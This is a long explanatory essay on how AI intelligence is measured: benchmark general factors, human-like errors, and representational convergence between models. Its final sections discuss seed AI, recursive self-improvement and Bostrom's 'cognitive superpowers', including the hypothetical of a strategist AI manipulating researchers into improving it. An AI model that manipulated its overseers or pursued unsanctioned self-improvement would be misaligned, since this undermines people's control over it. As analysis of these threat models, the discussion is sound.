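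Switching between two reference machines changes complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of only ten bits multiplies a weight by 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. The theoretical agent that is best under one machine can also score close to the minimum under another. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, and he and Leike concluded that it is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a natural reference machine, which nobody has done.

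A universal ranking would also have limited practical use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want the universally best agent to drive you, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. A self-driving car would be much safer, even though it would be useless in most possible environments. No computer can calculate the universal score exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it.

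Some rankings don't depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it ranks higher. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so no sensible weighting of that list could put GPT-4 first. The weights matter when each agent is better than the other at something, which is nearly always the case when comparing people with machines. Mind A and Mind B, from the first section, have the same average, so a little extra weight on arithmetic puts B ahead and a little extra on planning puts A ahead.

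### Is there a general factor in machines?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

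Language models show the same pattern even more strongly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

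These figures don't contradict the profile claim, because they measure something else. Suppose the average person scores 50 on both arithmetic and reading diagrams, and three models get the following scores.

| | Arithmetic | Reading diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 94 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 98 | 30 |

A single factor can explain all the variation in AI models' test scores even if every model is brilliant at arithmetic and hopeless at diagrams. This happens if the models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it begins by subtracting the average model's score on each test, which removes the gap between arithmetic and diagrams that makes the models unlike people. We should therefore expect a strong general factor if all models have much the same uneven profile but differ in overall ability, as the six systems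 tested by Prunty and colleagues mostly did.

A general factor also needn't be a single ability inside the machine. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 models and settings that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and a model's release date predicted about half of the differences in that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the share fell to 59.6%, although with so few models the true fall could be anything from zero to more than 30 points. The same kind of adjustment lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. So even among models of the same age, those that are good at one benchmark tend to be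 good at the rest. The reason may be a shared mechanism, more computing power, or developers who try to do well on every well-known benchmark.

Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. This improvement was small, and the simple average did better when he used a type of prediction method that fitted the data less well.

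To look for specialisation underneath the general factor, Krakauer removed the factor from the scores on his five benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that the factor was hiding a trade-off between different skills, but most of the effect comes from the subtraction. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others, and this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Krakauer also suggests that the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived, but his figure for the latest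 period comes from only four models.

The abilities of earlier models fit one scale less well. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors among 29 models, and different models led on each. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were best at predicting text but mediocre at reasoning, where the largest InstructGPT models were far ahead. The number of factors also depends on the tests and on the researcher's rule for when to stop counting factors. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks used images, so his general factor is little evidence of whether a model that programs well can also read a diagram.

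### What does "human level" mean?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should give up on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call a mind familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and they expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject. They object to the term "human-level intelligence" for three reasons. People move the standard whenever a machine meets it, as they did with chess. Nobody knows how to weigh one mix of abilities against another. And there is no principled reason to choose humans as the standard instead of apes, which presumably also have general intelligence.

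Some critics argue that an image classifier can't be intelligent if a tiny change to a picture, invisible to us, makes it give an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reply to this argument, pointing out that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. We can infer a blind spot from one bizarre error, or skill at IQ tests from one excellent IQ score, but not how intelligent a mind is in general.

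Their central claim is that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, because somebody could always build an equally plausible score that gave a very different result. The factor studies allow a rough test. The average correlation between Zhu's 12 benchmarks is 0.79. If every pair correlated at that level, you could split the benchmarks into any two groups of six, and the two group averages would correlate at

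(6 × 0.79) / (1 + 5 × 0.79) ≈ 0.96

Two people who used different halves of the list of benchmarks would rank the models in almost the same order. So for current language models, on benchmarks like these, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are wrong in practice. But their claim is about all possible goals and environments, and these benchmarks cover only a few kinds of task that can be given to a language model. The correlation between models also doesn't help us compare models with people, because we can't use it to decide how to weigh a machine's superior knowledge against its inability to remember yesterday.

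This helps explain why informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in *A Definition of AGI* fail that paper's standard, which requires them to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes the opposite argument, that current language models already qualify because we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". The two sides could agree on every test score and still disagree about how many gaps a general intelligence may have.

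In the 2002 paper discussed earlier, Yudkowsky argued that an AI was unlikely to remain equivalent to a human for long. The measurements support him if "equivalent" means equal in every ability, because computers surpassed humans at arithmetic before Turing wrote his 1950 paper. A machine could now equal us at everything only if somebody slowed its arithmetic down, as Turing imagined for the imitation game.

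If "equivalent" means equal overall, the claim can't be tested until somebody decides how much each ability counts. A machine with full marks for everything in *A Definition of AGI* except storing memories would score 90% until it overcame that weakness, but someone who cared mostly about knowledge and mathematics would say it had passed us years before.

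## How far do AI systems think like people after all?

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then reward the answers that people prefer, so much of what a model learns about how to argue, joke or apologise comes from us. This is the main reason to doubt that such systems are "extremely alien", as Bostrom expected most AIs to be.

Whether AI systems think like people depends on what has to match. Two pupils doing long division, for example, could be alike in output (they give the same answers), errors (they get the same sums wrong in the same way), representation (they see the same sums as similar to each other) or process (they go through the same steps). A pupil with a hidden calculator would match her classmates' right answers without sharing their method, but her answers would differ from theirs whenever they made a mistake.

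The best evidence that current AI systems resemble people is in their output. Many models also make the same errors as people, though the strongest have almost stopped making one of the best-known errors. Models' representations partly resemble one another and partly resemble ours. There is very little evidence that models produce their output through processes like ours.

### Predicting what people will choose

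In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a system called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They added new weights equal to only 0.15% of the model's total, and the training took about five days on one chip.

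The test was to predict the choices of people whose data Centaur had not seen. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made. Psychologists' specialised models gave 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave 56%. (These are geometric averages, converted from the −log *p* measure of error.)

Centaur also had some success predicting people's choices in experiments that were new to it. In a game called Maggie's farm, people choose repeatedly between three options, and the training data contained no games with exactly three. Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of 66%, while a specialised model gave them 38%, hardly better than guessing. Binz and colleagues had also kept logic problems out of the training data. On problems based on a law school admission test, Centaur gave people's actual answers a probability of only 19%, though Llama's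 figure was lower, at 15%.

Binz and colleagues then had Centaur play some of the games itself. In one with two options, it scored 54 points to people's 53, and its tendency to try the less familiar option was about as strong as theirs. Many language models lack this tendency, so Centaur probably got it from the extra training. Centaur is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn to behave like people, but weaker evidence that ordinary models do, because most developers are trying to produce right answers and typical human choices are often wrong.

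Two critiques argue that Centaur's good predictions do not make it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and the same method could fit data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) distinguishes how well a system performs a task from the structure that produces the performance. Binz and colleagues mostly compared performance, so according to the paper they would need a separate argument to show that Centaur's structure is human-like.

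The critics are right that predicting people's choices accurately doesn't show that Centaur thinks the way people do. A program can learn to predict late trains from old timetables without containing anything like a broken signal. But Centaur's success with new games shows that it learned something about how people choose that goes beyond particular experiments.

### Shared mistakes

A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a shared mistake is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared right answer. One human mistake is to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Many people agree that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to agree that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. The two arguments have the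 same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and several language models on logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. Both did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Both most often erred by accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Even among arguments of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models.

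Another of their tests was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and you have to choose which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. The task becomes much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped both people and models, but helped the models more. The models also generally did better than the people on this task. On much easier questions, the content made little difference to the accuracy of either.

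*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that researchers have since found the bias in other kinds of reasoning, including several rules of propositional logic. But newer models vary a great deal. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 of them on arguments like the one about students. Twelve did better when logic agreed with belief, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. Here are five of the twelve.

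| Model | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and had a gap of only 0.8 points. Training a model to reason at length doesn't always remove the bias either, as the Qwen model shows. But the most accurate models had almost no bias, so on this test getting better at logic made the best models less like people. A harder test might bring the bias back, because these models scored so close to 100% that there was little room for it to show.

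The mistake may also have a different cause in a model. We have already seen GPT-4 decode a cipher wrongly because "own" was a likelier word than "owl". A believable conclusion is usually likely text too, so a model could accept it for the same reason. People's bias might come from something similar, a habit of relying on what they know about the world, but we can't tell whether it does from the matching errors without examining the internal processes that produce them.

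### Do better models encode the world in the same way?

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a system encodes an input. In a neural network, it is a list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one encodes in similar ways. They can't compare the lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and numbers in the same position may encode different features.

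*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either might encode that world in much the same way.

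"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect AI networks to represent the world in similar ways as they become more capable. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to favour simple solutions, which stops large ones from each finding its own complicated way to fit the data. Brains also have to make sense of the world for many purposes, so if the argument is right, a capable machine should represent the world somewhat as we do.

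To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model encoded most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model encoded most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches in ten on average. Chance would give about 0.1 matches, so the likeness was real, but they left open whether a score of 0.16 should count as strong.

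"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" discusses several limits to its claim that AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Images and text can't always convey the same information. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a picture of "I believe in the freedom of speech". Systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge with the rest. If models do become more like people, this may be because researchers often try to build human-like systems, even though other kinds of intelligence are possible.

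### Measuring similarity

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. It compares two tables of similarities, one for each network:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

*K*ᵢⱼ is how similar inputs *i* and *j* are in the first network, and *L*ᵢⱼ is how similar they are in the second. To get each similarity, you subtract the network's average representation from its representations of both inputs, multiply the results together number by number, and add up the products. The sums run over all pairs of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. It is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

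Suppose three networks each encode a dog, a wolf and a car as a single number.

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Network B | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| Network C | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A and B have a CKA of 1, because every similarity in B is 100 times the corresponding similarity in A. Both group the dog with the wolf. C groups the dog with the car, but its CKA with A is still 0.25.

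The CKA of 0.25 between A and C is no evidence that they are similar. Shuffling C's three numbers at random gives a CKA with A of 0.25 two times in three and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. A score is evidence of similarity only if it is well above what shuffling produces.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied this check to real models. They showed that longer lists of numbers raise CKA even between unrelated networks, so larger models can appear more alike just because they are larger. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons, and the best of them may score well by chance.

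Their correction shuffles the pairing of inputs many times and finds the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5. When they report a best match between layers, they also take the best match from each shuffle.

Before calibration, the CKA between language and vision models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues had used, stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they increasingly share neighbours but not distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about the relations between things.

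In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation, suggesting that networks encode each object mainly as a combination of a few attributes. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so any good network places them close together. But one network may give more weight to fur and another to tameness, so the distance from dog to wolf can differ between the two networks. Bangachev and colleagues also found that different language models' encodings are more alike for common words than for rare ones, presumably because the models have had more chances to learn the common words.

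### How fine is the agreement?

The shared neighbours may reflect only broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report that the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. They use pictures of cars to explain the drop. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a set of millions, a vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

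Some of the fall comes from the measure itself. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 samples but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the larger test requires a much closer match. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% each time, the score stayed stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point. It also reports that calibrated CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, still changes with model size in the same direction at some layers, so it leaves the question of global convergence open.

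Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's ability and its likeness to vision models levelled off for recent models. The quality of the captions may be partly responsible. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested 21 language models and compared their scores on a broad test of knowledge with their likeness to a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, messy captions but 0.66 with careful, human-written descriptions of each picture. It was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Likeness to the vision model did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability, perhaps because a model can learn very little algebra from pictures.

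With good captions, a vision model and a language model scored above 0.3 on a measure of shared neighbours, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they encode different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which language models look most like vision models, so small differences in their scores are unreliable.

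Overall, different networks share broad categories and represent many of the same things as similar. But these studies compare machines only with other machines, which could share ways of grouping things that people don't use.

### Comparisons with people and brains

Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text represent the similarities between colours roughly as people perceive them. Such a model can learn from our writing that orange is closer to red than to green, even though it has never seen a colour. In the original research, larger models matched human perception more closely.

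Other researchers compare models with brain scans. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In most of them, researchers gave a person and a model the same story, fitted a linear formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's internal numbers, and measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

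Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But larger models also have longer lists of numbers, which give the formula more to use in its predictions, whether or not the model has learned anything. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and equally long lists. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed.

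Other results in the review suggest that some of the likeness is real. After Merlin and Toneva accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word, the model's activity still helped to predict activity in the brain's language regions. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions. The extra text gives a model far more knowledge than any person has, but apparently doesn't make it much more like a brain.

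López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that models and brains may share abstract representational structures. "May" seems right, because the formula can reweight a model's numbers in any way. A good prediction therefore shows that the model contains information related to the brain's activity, but the two could still organise that information very differently.

### From the same input to the answer

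Untrained models are also a useful check on comparisons between machines. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights.

Untrained networks can resemble each other more than trained ones do. An untrained network scrambles its input, but texts that share most of their words still tend to come out similar. Networks with similar designs therefore start with much the same similarities between texts, and training then changes these differently in each network. The scores above are raw CKA scores, which Gröger and colleagues showed can be inflated, but Usama and Chang also found untrained models more similar when they measured shared neighbours, with a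 score of 0.592 against 0.435 for trained models. High similarity between two trained models is therefore poor evidence that they learned the same thing, unless it exceeds the similarity they started with.

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models seem to process a question in similar ways at first and in different ways later. Some of the drop could instead arise because the last layers prepare the next token and the models have different lists of tokens.

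If models differ this much in how they reach an answer, they can't all be working as people do. Mathematics may be the exception. In the other three subjects, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, though for common sense the difference was tiny. In mathematics, they were more alike on problems that most of them got right, with a CKA of 0.89 compared with 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so any model that succeeds has to use one of them. If so, the best place to look for human-like processes is in tasks that allow few methods, though any resemblance found there would be due more to the task than to the model's mind.

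### Distinctions that we have no words for

Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even a perfect match between two representations wouldn't settle what they represent. Suppose that part of a network becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in bad light. It might represent dogs and sometimes activate by mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this kind of puzzle to argue that we can't tell what a state means simply by looking at what causes it. Landau and Keren think we also have to know what the rest of the system does with the state.

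Some of a language model's internal states may have no meaning that we could put into words. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. For example, the same pattern of activity might appear for certain contracts, some soup recipes and a few chess openings. Researchers could detect the pattern reliably and show that switching it off makes the model's answers worse, but still not know what those texts have in common.

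Pierucci and colleagues base part of their argument on a count. A network with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing them into two groups, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for only 300 states. We could never describe more than a tiny fraction of these divisions. But like Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, this one includes every possibility, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the divisions are arbitrary ones that no network uses.

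Their argument about how researchers search for concepts inside models is stronger. For example, to find out how a model encodes refusal, researchers usually collect examples of it refusing and complying, then look for activity that differs between the two. This method can find a human concept if the model has it, but not one that nobody thought to look for. The many familiar concepts found this way are therefore good evidence that models think partly as we do, but they are little help in estimating how much of a model's thinking is unlike ours.

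Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first look for patterns that recur reliably and affect what the model does, and only then try to interpret them. Whether trained models contain any xeno-representations is still an open question.

Researchers will also find it hard to tell a distinction that people can't grasp from one that they haven't named yet. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though they use one basic word for both. Researchers could test a distinction by showing people examples and checking whether they learn to sort new ones correctly.

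## Why might a mind that is weak at something be able to repair the weakness?

An English speaker who keeps confusing the two Russian blues can practise with colour samples until the difference is obvious. She can acquire the skill because she is still able to learn. By the same reasoning, an artificial mind that is good at learning, or at improving minds, could use that strength to get better at whatever it does badly.

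In the 2002 paper discussed earlier, Yudkowsky pictures a mind's abilities as a landscape, or "ability surface", whose height at each point is the mind's skill at one kind of task. Most peaks have little effect on their surroundings. Getting better at chess, for example, does little for your cooking. But a peak in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface, an idea Yudkowsky credits to the AI developer Peter Voss.

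So where a mind's strengths lie can matter more than how uneven they are. Mind B, from the first section, is best at arithmetic, but it has no obvious way to use arithmetic to get better at learning. If its strengths and weaknesses were swapped, it would be just as uneven, but it could use its talent for learning to get better at arithmetic.

Yudkowsky's account of how a mind could improve itself divides the mind into layers. Low-level subsystems, such as those that process images, give rise to general talents, which combine with expertise to produce competence in a field such as surgery. In ordinary learning, competence adds to expertise, since a surgeon who understands anatomy learns more from each operation. A machine with access to its own code could also use its programming competence to improve its talents and subsystems, which people can barely alter. Yudkowsky thinks each deeper layer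 takes more intelligence to improve. If so, it should be easier for a machine to fill gaps in its knowledge than to fix a badly designed subsystem.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky calls an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself a seed AI. He contrasts it with human culture, which he calls a weakly self-improving process. Each discovery makes further discoveries easier, so knowledge has grown faster and faster, but the brains that make the discoveries have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also improve the system that produces them. A scientist who reads a textbook on memory learns about memory, but a seed AI might also use the textbook to rebuild its own memory, and then learn more from the next textbook.

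A seed AI may not improve quickly at first, because it would have very little intelligence to apply to itself, whereas culture began with capable human brains. An AI too weak to understand complicated systems can't understand itself, because it is a complicated system. Yudkowsky calls this a chicken-and-egg limit. He expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that programmers supply. The automatic checks in reinforcement learning are such measures, so self-repair should be easiest to start in abilities that are easy to score.

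He also describes how the work might shift from people to the machine. At first the AI only tidies up code, as existing software tools do. Next it improves a few of its own components, but too few to speed up the project. Later it does a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. After that, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but they are better at it or have more time. His list stops there, though he points out that the obvious next steps are for the AI to match the programmers and then surpass them.

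Each improvement lets the AI see some new ways to improve. Yudkowsky's ladder question is whether those are enough to get it to the next improvement. If they are, it can keep improving without the programmers. If not, it stops until somebody helps.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do with its existing abilities, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building the abilities or tools it lacks. Nobody alive in 1700 could fly, but flight was within humanity's indirect reach, since people later invented aircraft.

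Bostrom applies this distinction to three types of superintelligence: a mind like ours but much faster, a very large group of minds working together, and a mind whose thinking is better than ours in the way ours is better than a chimpanzee's. Their direct reaches differ. The fast mind is best at long chains of steps, for example, while the group is best at work that splits into separate parts. But each could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so he concludes that all three have the same indirect reach. By this reasoning, we have this reach too if we can eventually create one of them.

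Bostrom thinks that an early seed AI might resemble a stereotypical nerd, good at mathematics and programming but oblivious to social life. He argues that if it were skilled enough at improving its own intelligence, it could develop new modules for empathy, political judgement or anything else it lacked.

Improving intelligence is one of Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers", along with strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at that task. A system could also use one superpower to gain the others less directly. For example, a brilliant strategist that couldn't program might get human researchers to choose to improve it.

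Bostrom says that *sufficient* skill at improving intelligence puts every other intellectual ability within reach. This is the most secure part of the argument, but it is close to being true by definition. If a machine tried and failed to give itself empathy, we could always say that its skill had been insufficient. The important question is whether a machine can become that skilled while it is still weak at other things. Bostrom says it is not clear whether a machine could have some of the superpowers yet go for a significant time without being able to acquire the rest.

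### Getting round a weakness

People with congenital amusia cannot recognise even simple tunes, but they can use a phone app to identify what is playing. The app compensates for the weakness without repairing it, since they still cannot recognise tunes on their own. Similarly, a machine repairs a weakness if it becomes better at the task unaided, and compensates for it if it gets good results in another way, such as by working faster, running copies of itself or using tools.

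Yudkowsky's example of how speed can compensate for a weakness is an optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into efficient instructions for a chip. It doesn't understand what the code is for, and a good programmer may write better instructions for a short, critical passage. But it is fast and doesn't get bored, so it can optimise a whole program far more thoroughly than a person could in the same time. A fast enough machine can be very inefficient and still finish before a person. If it needs ten times as many steps as a lawyer to draft a contract but takes each step 10,000 times faster, it will finish a thousand times sooner.

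Extra copies of a mind are less versatile than extra speed. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one.

Copies also help much more when someone can check their answers. Suppose each copy of a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. If you run eleven copies, there is a 91% chance that at least one is right, and an automatic check would pick it out. Without a check, you might let the copies vote, but if all the failures give the same wrong answer, the right answer will win only about 1% of the time.

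Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could write a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone. He expects the same to be true of other problems whose parts are too closely connected for people to solve and check separately.

If we judge machines by their results, compensating for a weakness is enough to support the claim that they can repair it. But compensation usually improves their other abilities less than repair does. A calculator shows that 17 × 24 is 408, but someone who learns to work it out may notice a pattern that is useful in algebra. Still, compensation can sometimes lead to repair. A machine could use many copies of itself and a reliable check to collect correct solutions, then train on them until a single copy could solve such problems alone.

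### How fast could a mind improve?

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the system itself, the team building it and the rest of the world. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system starts to contribute more of this effort than everyone else combined.

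After the crossover, a more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself. This feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because growth also depends on recalcitrance, or how hard further improvement is. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, intelligence grows exponentially. In another of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and 18 months after the crossover the formula gives infinite intelligence, though physical limits would intervene before then. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

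Recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve, can also rise and fall. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy again. It can also look higher than it is. Suppose a machine has a set of special tricks that score 50 on some task and a general reasoner that scores 20 but improves by 10 points a year. If the machine always uses whichever is better, its score will stay at 50 for three years and then rise by 10 points a year. A tester who gave up after two years would wrongly conclude that the weakness was permanent.

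One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance now looks weak. He imagined a machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, and suggested that it might master the Library of Congress within weeks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on this part of the book, one participant asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet while learning to read. The participant was right about language models, which process an enormous amount of text in pretraining, before they are any good at reasoning. Most of this easy gain is therefore gone by the time they could make the best use of it.

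### When the weak ability is part of the repair

Bostrom's ratio is about intelligence as a whole, but the repair claim is about particular abilities. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what difference this makes. Let *w* be the weak ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, let *r* be the machine's research skill, and let *t* be the time in years. In case A, research skill does all the work:

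d*w*/d*t* = 0.5 *r* (1 − *w*)

The factor (1 − *w*) slows progress as the ability approaches its maximum. If *r* is 1 and *w* starts at 0.2, then *w* = 1 − 0.8e^(−0.5*t*), which reaches 0.9 after about 4.2 years. Doubling *r* halves that time. An example might be a machine that is bad at reading diagrams but good at designing and training vision systems.

In case B, the machine needs the weak ability in order to repair it:

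d*w*/d*t* = 0.5 *w* (1 − *w*)

The same rise now takes about 7.2 years. An example might be a machine that is bad at noticing its own mistakes. It would have to notice when it had missed one, which is what it is bad at.

Human engineers could help with the repair. If they contribute a constant 0.1, the equation becomes d*w*/d*t* = 0.5 (*w* + 0.1)(1 − *w*). The table shows how many years each machine takes to reach 0.9.

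| | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, *r* = 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Case A, *r* = 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Case B | 7.2 | 13.6 |
| Case B with human help | 6.0 | 8.2 |

How bad the machine is at the start hardly matters in case A but matters a great deal in case B, where a machine that starts at exactly zero never improves on its own. Even a little human help would get that machine to 0.9 in about 8.4 years. So a machine is least able to repair a weakness alone when the repair requires the skill it lacks and it has hardly begun to acquire that skill. This is also when outside help makes the most difference.

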